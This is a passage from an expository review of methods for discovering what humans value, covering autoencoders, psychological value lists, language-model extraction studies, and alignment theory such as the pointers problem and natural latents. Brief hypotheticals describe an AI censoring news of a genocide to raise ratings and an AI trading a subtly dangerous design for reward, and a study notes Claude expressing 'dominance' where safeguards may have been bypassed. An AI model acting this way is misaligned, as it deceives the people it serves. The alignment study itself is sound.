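Debate should be especially useful for proposing candidates. If the assistant has four explanations for the family's long drive instead of one, it is more likely to include the grandmother. But all the personas come from a language model, so they may share its blind spots. A reason that sounds convincing in a debate may also have had nothing to do with the person's choice. Kingslin and colleagues also report that language models preferred the new constitutions to the alternatives, but this is weak evidence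 that the people who made the choices would recognize their own reasons.

### How the autoencoder's settings affect the list

A sparse autoencoder doesn't find a natural number of variables in the data. The researchers choose how many patterns it has, and this changes the list. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 patterns produced 24 distinct, well-described variables, and one with 128 patterns produced 72. Averaged over all seven datasets, the share of patterns that were distinct and well described fell from 39% to 29%, which still means that the larger autoencoder found about three times as many. (The paper isn't consistent about the smaller size, since another of its tables implies 56%.)

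Movva and colleagues defend using 32 variables as a balance between coverage and readability, and point out that larger autoencoders didn't predict choices any better. This defense is reasonable for summarizing a dataset but weaker for finding everything that people care about, because some of the additional variables could matter a great deal to a few people, or in a few situations, without improving the average prediction. An AI searching for candidate values should probably use a larger autoencoder and accept some repetition.

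The random starting point of training could also affect the list. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF from different starting points and found that a variable from one usually had a close match in the other. Replacing the embedding model also gave similar variables. These checks appear in the published version but not in the preprint (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They cover only one dataset, though, and the matching procedure pairs each variable with its nearest neighbor even if the two aren't very close. One of the printed matches pairs withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with giving a brief, unspecific answer, which would be quite different things to care about.

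### Records of other choices

The variables in these studies mostly describe the responses themselves, such as their tone, their format and whether they answer the question. This is expected, since participants were choosing between pieces of text. An AI can learn very little about what someone values in a friendship from, for example, their preference for numbered lists.

Neither method has to be limited to chatbots. The driving assistant could write a short description of each route the family was offered, mark the one they took, and look for differences that predict their choices. If the descriptions mentioned whose houses each route passed, either method might well find that the grandmother's house affects those choices. Otherwise, the assistant would have to learn about her elsewhere, most likely from what the family says and writes.

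## Extracting candidates from language

People talk about what they care about, so their words are an obvious source of candidates. If the driving assistant could read the family's messages, it might find "let's look in on Gran on the way" and identify the variable it was missing. Psychologists have been listing human values for decades, some working from theory and others from the words in a dictionary. AI researchers who want a ready-made list usually borrow one based on theory.

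### Where the standard lists come from

Milton Rokeach defined values as lasting beliefs that some ways of behaving, or some states of existence, are better than others. He called the ways of behaving "instrumental" values and the states "terminal" values. His 1967 survey, which covers 36 values, became a standard source.

Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, started from a theory of why people have values. They argued that everyone faces three requirements, which are biological needs, coordination with other people, and society's demands for the welfare and survival of the group, and that values are how people think about these requirements. They used the three requirements to derive eight domains of values, including enjoyment, security, achievement and social power.

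Schwartz and Bilsky tested the theory with ratings of Rokeach's 36 values by 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany. A statistical method turned the ratings into a kind of map of the values, and in both countries the map divided into regions that fit the theory. This is good evidence for the grouping, but the ratings can't reveal values missing from Rokeach's list. Schwartz and Bilsky acknowledge that a universal scheme might need more values and more domains.

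By the time Schwartz published *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), the theory had ten types of value and evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. The ten are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) write that the ten types are meant to cover the core values recognized in cultures around the world, and report that they include the categories of earlier theories. That overlap is a useful check, although the earlier theories could all have missed the same values.

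The theory also counts something as a value only if it applies across situations, which excludes a variable as particular as passing one grandmother's house. "Benevolence" might describe the family's motive, but the assistant couldn't infer from it which road to take.

### Going through the dictionary

The lexical method relies less on a theorist's judgment. It assumes that if something matters in daily life, people will need to talk about it and will have a word for it. Psychologists had long used this idea to classify personality traits before they applied it to values. Morales–Vives, De Raad and Vigil–Colet (2012), in *Psycholexical Value Factors in Spain and Their Relation with Personality Traits*, applied it to Spanish in five steps:

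1. They took a database of 31,428 common Spanish words.
2. One researcher removed words unrelated to human behavior or thought, which left 9,762, and then words that clearly didn't describe values, which left 2,356.
3. Panels of three and then eight judges decided which of these described values. After two judges had removed synonyms, 566 words remained.
4. A group of 532 university students rated, on a five-point scale, how far each value guided them.
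5. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, grouped the words whose ratings rose and fell together. If students who give "prestige" a high score also tend to give "fame" one, both words belong to the same factor.

Statistically, the researchers could have kept from five to ten factors. They chose seven because some factors in the larger solutions made no sense to them. They then compared the seven with Schwartz's ten types, using words on their list that stood for each type.

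| Spanish factor | Some of its words | Match among Schwartz's types |
|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | prestige, leadership, beauty | Power |
| Competence | learning, intelligence, initiative | Universalism |
| Love and happiness | affection, cheerfulness, fun | Hedonism |
| Benevolence | generosity, compassion, politeness | Benevolence |
| Equilibrium | relaxation, temperance, good sense | Only partly covered |
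| Family | married life, home, job security | Weak |
| Idealism | ecology, rebelliousness, nationalism | Weak to moderate |

Family, idealism and a calm, sensible life formed separate groups with no close counterpart in Schwartz's list. The Spanish list would have helped the driving assistant more, since "family" at least relates to the grandmother.

The comparison doesn't prove that Schwartz overlooked these things, because a factor is only a way of grouping words, and he may group the same words differently. Job security, for example, sounds like part of his "security". When De Raad and other colleagues later argued for the lexical approach, Schwartz largely dismissed their objections in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017) and pointed to links between their findings and his theory. The Spanish sample was also narrow. Most of the students were women, and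 more than 80% were studying psychology or teaching.

The 566 words are probably more useful than the seven factors to an AI looking for candidates. The factors account for only 34.5% of the variation in the ratings, so they leave out most of the differences in what students care about.

The early sorting matters more than it seems to. In step 2, the researcher discarded words with a negative connotation, so the study could hardly have discovered something that people mainly want to avoid. Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues (2019), in *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*, let people rate 1,060 English words by how committed they were to approaching or avoiding each one. Four components emerged, and one of them was "negativity prevention". (The others were prominence, inclusiveness and tradition.)

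A later lexical study, *What is the "Opposite" of a Value?*, looked only at goals that the average person tries to avoid, and summarized them as elitism, rebellion and disrepute. Yet "rebelliousness" was one of the words grouped under idealism for the Spanish students. The difference may come from the language or from the students. Either way, an AI can't safely assume that a word names something everyone considers good.

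### Values that Claude expresses

A language model can read far more text than a panel of judges, and it can name a value that the text only implies. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a language model this way on conversations between people and Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. Their main catalogue lists values expressed by the AI rather than what humans care about, so the paper is relevant here mainly for its method.

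"Values in the Wild" sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model removed those whose answers were mostly factual, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then gave a short label to each normative consideration that seemed to influence a response. If a user complains that their job doesn't suit them, the label might be "personal agency" if the AI suggests reshaping the role, or "professional growth" if it suggests using the job to learn new skills.

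This produced 3,307 different values. To organize them, the researchers converted the labels into embeddings, clustered these, generated a name for each cluster and edited the names by hand. They repeated the clustering to get 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of all occurrences. Everything on Rokeach's and Schwartz's lists seemed to have an equivalent in the new list, which also included values that are rare in theirs, such as "logical coherence".

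The lower levels preserve distinctions that a short list would lose. "Autonomy", for example, appears separately for patients, learners and teams at work. The values also vary widely in frequency. Claude expressed "helpfulness" in 23.4% of the conversations, but three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%, or fewer than about 125 conversations.

Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8% of the time. This supports the labels Claude gave, but it doesn't measure how many values Claude missed.

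Huang and colleagues also made a second list, of 2,483 values that users expressed. This is closer to what an AI would need, but three features of the study limit its use for finding candidates:

- To protect privacy, the model recorded only values that users stated outright. If someone planning a reunion says that they want to strengthen family bonds, "family bonds" goes on the list. If they only compare the cost of a resort and a campground, the model doesn't infer that they want everyone to be able to afford it.
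- The system discards anything that appears in only one or a few conversations. This also protects privacy, but it would delete the grandmother.
- People mostly use a chatbot to get something done. The most common human value was "authenticity", and the tasks where it came up most were writing marketing material, fiction and career documents. Someone who wants an advertisement to sound authentic has revealed little about what they want from life.

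The result also depends on how the researchers ask. With the prompt for human values, they found some in 45.1% of conversations. But where the paper describes how Claude responded to users' values, it reports that 64.3% of conversations contained them.

### Building a list from dilemmas

People say more about their own lives when they ask strangers for advice. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma has two options, with the benefits and drawbacks of both. GPT-4o summarized the core value behind each option in one to four words. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, it gave "fulfillment" and "stability".

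The result was 2,288 distinct values, which the researchers grouped by the method of Huang and colleagues. The formula for the number of groups at each level is

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

where n_l is the number of groups at level l, n_base is the number of values at the start, n_top is the number of groups wanted at the top, and L is the number of levels. Chen and colleagues set n_top and L to 4, so each level should have about 12% as many groups as the one below: 2,288, then 276, 33 and 4. After they merged groups with similar names, the actual numbers were 2,288, 175, 33 and 4. "Perseverance in love", for example, became part of "loyalty in relationship", then "commitment", then "benevolence and connection".

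The other three groups at the top are "exploration and growth", "security and stability" and "achievement and impact". Chen and colleagues point out that the four groups closely match the four broad categories into which Schwartz sorts his ten types, and take this as support for their list. The match is less impressive because the number four did not come from the data, and because GPT-4o, which named the groups, was very likely trained on a good deal of text about Schwartz.

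Their check on the grouping has a similar weakness. Two of the researchers sorted 458 of the values into the four top groups by hand, and where they agreed, the algorithm's answer matched theirs 96.7% of the time. But they had to choose one of the four, so they couldn't report that a value needed a fifth group.

Unlike a dictionary, the dilemmas show which values conflict. The most common conflict was between stability and growth on the career forum, and between security and connection on the friendship forum. An AI can count these conflicts to find which trade-offs it most needs to learn, though the counts don't reveal the weights. However, GPT-4o had to name a single value for each option, so if the family takes the long road for both the grandmother and the trees, one of those reasons goes unrecorded.

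### Fixed lists and open lists

Other researchers begin with a codebook, a fixed list of categories that readers assign to each text. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, took theirs from earlier work based on Schwartz's theory. They used it to analyze answers from 1,500 PRISM participants, who had described in a few sentences how an AI should behave.

Participants most often requested truthfulness (49%), and no other category reached a quarter of them. The paper's table lists ten categories that nobody requested, including inner harmony, meaning in life and democracy. (The text gives nine, leaving out democracy.) An advantage of a fixed list is that it shows which values are absent, while open extraction yields only those that are present.

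But the borrowed list didn't fit the answers, so after reading them, the researchers added two categories and changed three. One of the new categories, whether an AI should seem human, was the ninth most mentioned of 51. Of the people who mentioned it, 57% were in favor and 33% were against. The original list had no separate category for this disagreement.

The codebook's categories also didn't always match what people wrote. Many participants wanted the AI to admit when it isn't sure. The codebook had no category for this, so the coders divided these requests between "prudence" and "interpretability", and neither total shows how common they were. Huang and colleagues, who started with no list, include "epistemic humility" as a separate value. "Truthfulness" has the opposite problem, because it combines people who want expert consensus with people who want unpopular opinions.

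The dilemmas and the PRISM answers suggest that very different things matter to people, and the difference in method explains only part of this. Commitment appears in the top five conflicts on three of the four forums, but only two PRISM participants asked for loyalty, presumably because people expect loyalty from a partner or a friend and not from a chatbot. A proper comparison would require applying both methods to the same texts.

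For open extraction, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first had a language model read the answers in sequence and build its own codebook. The categories were useful at the start but became too broad or repetitive as the model read more, and the model rarely corrected them. Chen and colleagues avoided this by labeling each option separately and grouping the labels afterwards.

Readers may also disagree about which values a text expresses. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The two human coders of the PRISM answers reached 0.49. In Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), *Taking a SEAT*, five people used a list based on Schwartz's theory to label 50 comments by Dutch citizens on energy policy, and their kappa was 0.0144. The same people agreed fairly well about the comments' topics (0.514), so they evidently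 understood the comments. Chen and colleagues report 0.833, but their reviewers only had to accept or reject a label that GPT-4o had already justified, which is much easier than choosing one.

A sensible compromise is to propose candidates by open extraction and then count them with a fixed list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did a version of this. One of them freely labeled 400 answers before they settled on a codebook.

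### What the words leave out

All of these methods assume that what matters to people appears in their language, and this isn't always true.

Some variables can't be named in a single word. "Being told when someone is unsure" needs a phrase, and so does nearly everything particular to one family. Even a value with an ordinary name can be missed for trivial reasons. The Spanish database had no words longer than 12 letters, which would exclude *independencia* (independence) but not *autonomía* (autonomy). Morales-Vives and colleagues also report that an earlier Dutch study kept 641 value words and found no direct synonym among them for 25 of the words in Schwartz's survey.

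It is harder to show that a language lacks a word. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* could use only 168 common items from lists of 641 Dutch and 496 German words. But different judges had shortened the two lists, so they may well have removed translations of many of the unmatched words. Language models help because they can produce phrases, but Huang and colleagues warn that their short English labels may underrepresent the perspectives of other cultures.

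Other values are too obvious to mention. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that people may take for granted whatever an AI already does well. People don't always do so, since 22% asked for politeness even though chatbots are already polite. Still, the fact that nobody requested ten of the categories is weak evidence that nobody cares about them. Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted or reframed what a user wanted. If people are similar, their complaints and arguments should reveal more about their values than ordinary conversation does.

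A language model may also report the values that are common in its training text instead of those in the text it is analyzing. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, which was the most common value on their list. The three models that Chen and colleagues tested on the dilemmas also had leanings, and chose the option based on benevolence and connection least often. But Claude also found values that its developers wouldn't have wanted it to express, such as "dominance" and "amorality", so it doesn't simply repeat what it learned to approve of. These values led Anthropic to conversations where users may have got around Claude's safeguards.

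A test that reversed people's recorded choices showed that Inverse Constitutional AI could pick up preferences the model didn't share. Extraction from text could be tested in a similar way. Researchers could have people write about a decision while caring about something unusual, such as how many bridges a route crosses, without naming it directly. If the model returns "efficiency" and "safety" whatever the texts contain, its list reflects the model more than the writers.

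## Inferring candidates from human minds

Choices, corrections and words are all behavior. To learn from them what someone wants, an AI has to assume something about how well people act on their wants. The driving assistant assumed that the family usually picks the better of two routes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an AI can't learn both what people want and how well they act on it from behavior alone. This is one reason to look for candidates in the mind, among the concepts people use, the comparisons they make in their heads and the feelings that go with them.

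### One behavior, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two hidden parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, π, which is a rule that says what the person does in each situation. All of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness goes into the planner. What an AI can observe is

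π = p(R)

Suppose the family always takes the long road, and the assistant also knows exactly what they would do in every other situation. At least three explanations fit everything it knows.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| The family competently pursues a goal | 1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest score |
| The family pursues the opposite goal with perfect incompetence | −1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest score |
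| The family has no goal | 0 for everything | Follows a fixed rule and ignores the scores |

If the family is competent, the assistant should keep taking the long road. If they are perfectly incompetent, they hate the long road and the assistant should take the short one. If they have no goal, either road will do.

Many more explanations fit. Theorem 1 states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the family's policy. The family's visits are therefore consistent with wanting the grandmother to be miserable. None of the explanations in the table mentions her, because they attach scores to whatever the family does, much as Google's system attached a bonus to one road in Nottingham.

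Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every score doesn't change what a person should do, so nobody needs to determine the scale. Another kind of ambiguity disappears if the AI watches a competent person in enough different environments. More watching can't remove the ambiguity between planners and rewards, because the assistant already knows what the family would do in every environment.

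Inferring the wrong reward function can lead to very bad results. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about faulty reward signals to show that, whatever the AI does, there is a reward function under which its regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) is at least half of the largest regret possible. The AI can't rule that function out, because every reward function fits the person's behavior.

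### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

A perfectly incompetent family sounds absurd, and the natural reply is that an AI should favor simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits also contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
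2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the explanations in the table. "Score 1 for whatever the policy does" is one of those lines.
3. All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include every bias and its size. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. No simple account of rationality predicts that difference. A realistic explanation also depends on judgments that vary. American and Indian participants in another study explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

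Suppose the AI halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit in the explanation's program. A realistic explanation that is 100 bits longer than an absurd one then starts with odds of about 10^30 to 1 against it. Observing more behavior can't shift those odds, because both explanations predict the same behavior.

The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which the paper supports with examples but doesn't prove. Another part of the result doesn't depend on it. Given any explanation, we can reverse every score in the reward function and have the planner reverse the scores back before using them. The behavior is unchanged and the program is barely longer. So even if the right explanation were very short, an AI couldn't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.

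Simplicity again depends on the language used to measure it, so both parts of the result assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a score take little code. Someone could invent a language that favors the right explanation, but only if they already knew that explanation.

### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. These assumptions concern what counts as sensible behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. They hope a small set would let an AI infer the rest from data.

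Asking people doesn't avoid the problem, because an answer is also an action. A speaker so incompetent that she always said the opposite of what she meant would say she loved her grandmother if she hated her. Taking answers at face value assumes that people mostly mean what they say. This is a very good assumption, but a designer has to build it in.

One objection to the argument is that people don't contain a separate planner and reward function. If an urge makes someone buy ice cream, it seems perverse to call the urge a hatred of ice cream that the person acts on incompetently, rather than a liking for it. This seems right about ice cream, and it shows how natural some normative assumptions are. But the objection treats whatever moves people to act as something they want, which is wrong for the parents who give in to a fuss about burgers.

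Evidence from the brain would help with part of the problem. A brain that compares options and acts on the comparison differs physically from one that follows a fixed rule, so an AI that could inspect a person's brain might rule out the explanation that the person has no goal. To tell a goal from its opposite, somebody would still have to decide which brain signals mean "better".

### The pointers problem

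In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, an independent researcher, describes a difficulty that would remain even if people were perfectly rational. He models a person as an ideal reasoner who gives a probability to everything and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The reasoner has a world model, an internal picture that explains and predicts what happens. Most of the model's variables are latent, which means the person infers them without observing them directly. For example, people infer trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches their eyes.

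The trouble comes from combining several ordinary facts:

1. People value latent variables. The family cares about the grandmother's happiness, and the light that reaches their eyes from her face matters only as evidence of it.
2. They care about the true value of the variable and not their own estimate of it. If the assistant tricked them into thinking that she was happy, it would not have given them what they wanted.
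3. The variable exists in the family's world model. The AI has a different model, built to predict well, which may contain nothing that corresponds to it.
4. People can only judge what they are shown, and nobody can look at a whole world.

An AI that relies on the person's world model inherits that model's mistakes, but the AI's own model may have no variable to plug into the person's values. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because the variables in a person's world model seem, to that person, to point at real things. The AI has to find out which things, if any, they point at.

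Wentworth's main example is an AI that learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The AI doesn't yet know that the genocide matters, so it doesn't choose pictures that show it, and the person ranks this world about as high as one without a genocide. Occasionally a picture shows mass graves, most likely in a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

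Some invented numbers show how strong this lesson could be. Suppose that a person scores a world 0 if they see evidence of a genocide and 10 if they don't. The pictures reveal a genocide 60% of the time with a free press and 5% of the time under censorship. A world with a genocide then scores 4 on average with a free press and 9.5 under censorship, while a world without one scores 10. Starting from a genocide and a free press, censoring the news raises the average score by 5.5 and preventing the genocide raises it by 6. If censorship is much easier, the AI will choose it, and preventing the genocide would then add only 0.5.

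Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this. They would need a world model good enough to correctly predict everything each action leads to, and the action would have to make sense within that model. People who lived before modern science could not have ranked plans for genetic engineering.

The pointers problem also limits what choices can reveal. Most people would prefer a stranger on another continent to be happy, but nothing they do makes a predictable difference to that stranger. They can make good decisions without thinking about the stranger, because they only need to compare what their options would change. Their behavior would be the same if they didn't care. So a search through records of choices will miss many variables like the stranger's happiness, even if the records are complete and the people in them never make mistakes.

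### Variables that don't survive a better model

Wentworth also asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, the AI can't make them happy, and it shouldn't merely convince the person that the ghosts are happy.

Most people's values don't involve ghosts, and someone who learned that ghosts don't exist would go on protecting their family as before. The problem is more serious for a person whose reasons for honesty and hard work all involve pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. They might react to the news in several ways, and they may not now trust any of those reactions. An AI that predicted their reaction and took it as their true values would skip what they most need help with, which is working out how to respond.

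Depression is a more realistic case. People usually speak of it as one thing that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists regard it as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI with a detailed model of the symptoms might have no variable for depression, although people want it to reduce depression. The AI should not aim to persuade people that their depression has gone, and it would be worse at reducing depression if it adopted their simpler model of a single cause.

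One suggestion is for the AI to translate between the two models as faithfully as it can. Another is for it to use people's own standards to decide which model to trust. A patient may trust an experienced psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own, without understanding how the psychiatrist makes it. Similarly, an AI could use whichever model people would expect, on reflection, to track the things they care about. This handles the ghosts better than translation does, because the AI can also learn from the person how to respond when a variable turns out not to exist. It also treats the person as someone who learns and has ways of changing their mind, rather than as someone with a fixed world model. But people need some understanding of an AI before they have good grounds to trust it over themselves.

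Critics of the pointers problem have also argued that a capable AI will know what people mean by their words, so the phrase "the grandmother's happiness" would be enough to identify the variable. This objection has become stronger since 2020 because language models can now name the values in hundreds of thousands of conversations.

One reply is that knowing what someone means doesn't make an AI act on it. Suppose an AI's training rewards it whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still hand over a design with side effects that the person won't notice until later. This is a fair warning, but it concerns how to make an AI care about a variable it has already found. The other reply is more relevant to finding candidates. An AI may use a familiar word for an unfamiliar concept,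 much as physicists kept the word "gravity" while their theories of it changed. For example, an AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out the safety measures that people take for granted.

### Natural latents

People and AIs may have different world models, so it would be useful to know which variables must appear in both. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, variables with two particular properties can always be recovered from another model.

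Their setup has two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2. For example, X1 could be what a passer-by sees in the grandmother's windows, and X2 what a caller hears on her phone. When she is at home, either the kitchen light or the sitting-room light is on, and she answers the phone with either "Hello" or "Yes?". Assume that her choice of greeting has nothing to do with which room she is in. When she is away, the house is dark and nobody answers. Call the latent variable "at home" Λ. It has both properties:

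- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent once Λ is known. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ). Someone who already knows that she is at home learns nothing about her greeting from the lights.
- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to work out Λ. The windows show whether she is at home, and so does the phone.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Two well-separated portions of the gas have nothing in common except their temperature, which can be found by measuring either portion.

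By Theorem 1 of the paper, any variable with mediation determines any variable with redundancy. The proof is short when both properties hold exactly. Suppose M mediates between X1 and X2, and Λ can be worked out from either of them. Once M is known, X1 and X2 are independent, so the values of Λ worked out from each are also independent. But those two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they don't vary. Λ is therefore fixed once M is known.

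The AI may have no variable for "at home" and might instead track the grandmother's position to the nearest meter. If her position fully explains the connection between the lights and the phone, it must also determine whether she is at home, so the family's variable can be calculated from the AI's.

Theorem 2 shows that only natural latents have this guarantee. Suppose the family's variable has mediation and they want to be sure of recovering it from any other variable that has mediation. The AI could use X1 itself as its variable, which has mediation because nothing about X1 remains to be explained once X1 is known. So the family's variable has to be recoverable from X1 alone and, for the same reason, from X2 alone, which together make up the redundancy condition.

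The properties rarely hold exactly, so the theorems allow for error. The paper measures a failure of redundancy as H(Λ | X), the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing one observable. For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. Seeing the results of the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Theorem 1 then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most twice that, or about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are very nearly fair.

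### How much of what people value is natural

The guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold between people and a very capable AI. Both must make the same predictions about X1 and X2 and agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, though they can disagree about everything else. The first assumption fails where the AI predicts better than people do, which is where it is most useful. The AI's variable must also explain everything that connects X1 and X2.

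Natural latents don't always exist, either. An exact one exists only if the observables share some feature that can be determined from each of them alone, and are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be approximate in most interesting cases.

The theorems would also not identify the grandmother's happiness if its outward signs were unreliable. She might smile at the window and sound cheerful on the phone to avoid worrying the family. Neither observation would determine whether she was happy, so the redundancy condition would fail. An AI could explain both observations with a variable for cheerful behavior and have no variable for how she feels. Wentworth stresses in his post on pointers that people care about such differences between things that look the same. Natural latents seem more promising for variables that leave reliable traces in several places, such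 as whether a person is alive or a forest is standing. Some feelings could also leave such traces if the AI had a wider range of observations.

The theorems also prove only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and AIs would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Their evidence that people and machines share concepts in practice is indirect. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out the things a word is likely to mean. Researchers have also found many features inside neural networks that people can interpret. This makes it plausible that an AI will have variables for trees and faces, but it is weaker evidence that an AI will have them for loyalty or dignity.

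*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone new to the field, criticizes the literature for big gaps and too much hand-waving between the mathematics and its examples. The criticism seems justified for values, since the worked examples in *Natural Latents* involve gases, dice and coins, and none of them depends on what people care about.

### A proof that failed and its replacement

Recent work has mostly been about how to find natural latents in data. The redundancy requirement is strict, and a weaker version is easier to test for. Suppose the temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, looking at the mirror gives you no more information about the person's skin. Once you know the state of the mirror, looking at their skin gives you almost no more information about the temperature, and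 the reverse is also true. But you can't work out the exact temperature from either observation. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like this a stochastic natural latent, and call one that meets the strict requirement a deterministic natural latent.

This example also has a deterministic natural latent, which is roughly whether the room is above or below the temperature at which the mirror changes, but only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature. The question is whether a stochastic natural latent always comes with a deterministic one of similar quality. If it does, researchers can search data for stochastic latents, which are easy to find, and still get the guarantee about translation.

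In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step turned out to be invalid and they couldn't repair it. A year later, they added a link to a new proof, which Lorell had produced with the help of language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The new proof shows that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a constant times the total error of any stochastic one.

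The new proof originally had C = 1,771. If the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, this guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.77 bits. That guarantee is useless for two yes-or-no observables, because a variable that never changes has an error of at most 1 bit. Contributors have since reduced C to 96, which lowers the guarantee in this example to 0.096 bits. Numerical experiments suggest that the true constant is about 2. The new proof closes a gap in the theory, but it doesn't make it more likely that the variables people care about are natural latents.

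### Comparisons people make in their heads

Even a perfect translation between models would not show which variables a person values. For example, the temperature of a gas is a natural latent, but people don't care about the temperature of most gases. An AI would also need some sign in the person's mind that they consider one state of a variable better than another.

Stuart Armstrong proposed such a sign, the partial preference, in *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), which takes up the search for normative assumptions. A person has a partial preference when they imagine two situations that differ in one or a few respects, leave everything else in the background, and find one better. On the way to the pool, a parent might think, "If we go straight there, Gran will be sitting at the window and nobody will wave." The two situations differ in whether somebody waves to the grandmother, so the comparison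 supplies both a candidate variable and the direction the parent prefers. The normative assumption is that a comparison like this shows something the person wants.

Partial preferences have a clear advantage over records of choices. They could include the happiness of strangers, because people can compare situations they will never influence. They can also reveal something a person wants but fails to act on. If the parent has the thought about waving but takes the short road because the children are late, the thought is still evidence that the grandmother matters to the parent, even though the choice is evidence against it.

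An AI would need a record of these comparisons. Brain scans are far from detailed enough to supply one, so for now it would have to ask people to think aloud or answer brief questions about imagined situations. Both methods bring back the risk of an interviewer putting ideas into people's heads. The AI would also have to connect the grandmother in the parent's thoughts to the actual woman at the window, which is the pointers problem again.

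A person may also reject their own fleeting comparison. Someone might enjoy imagining a rival's failure, then feel ashamed a moment later. Armstrong therefore takes into account people's preferences about their own preferences when he combines partial preferences into a single utility function. Weighing these against each other is one of the hardest parts of the plan and requires further normative assumptions.

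The agenda reports no experiments, but part of it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could have people think aloud while making everyday decisions, extract the variables that their comparisons depend on, and then offer new choices whose options differ in one of those variables for the first time. If the extracted variables predicted these choices better than variables taken from past behavior, that would be good evidence that the comparisons reveal something choices don't.

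### Feelings attached to concepts

Kaj Sotala suggests a different sign in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016). He borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Such a system often keeps a value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation onward. Sotala hypothesizes that the brain stores its value function partly in concepts, by giving them an emotional coloring that depends on the context, and that these concepts are a person's values.

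On this account, the family cares about visits because the concept of visiting the grandmother feels warm to them, and that feeling reflects what past visits have been like. The feeling also depends on context, so the same visit may feel different when she has the flu or when it is the fourth that week.

To infer candidates from a person's mind, an AI would need to know which concepts the person has and how they feel about each one in a range of situations. Ratings, facial expressions, heart rate and brain scans carry some information about feelings, but none directly shows which concept a feeling is about. If someone pushes a robot's arm away without knowing why, for example, the AI could vary one thing at a time, such as the arm's speed, its distance or what it is holding, and see when the person stops tensing up.

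Sotala draws on existing research into emotion and moral judgment, but his paper doesn't test the definition by using it to learn anyone's values. The definition's main weakness as a source of candidates is that people's feelings often don't match what they endorse. A person with a phobia has strong feelings about spiders and may wish they didn't. People may also feel nothing about things they believe matter, such as a small change in the risk of a distant disaster. And because past rewards shape the feelings, a concept can feel good only because it used to lead to something else, so this method could easily mistake means for ends.

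### Values as learned concepts in the brain

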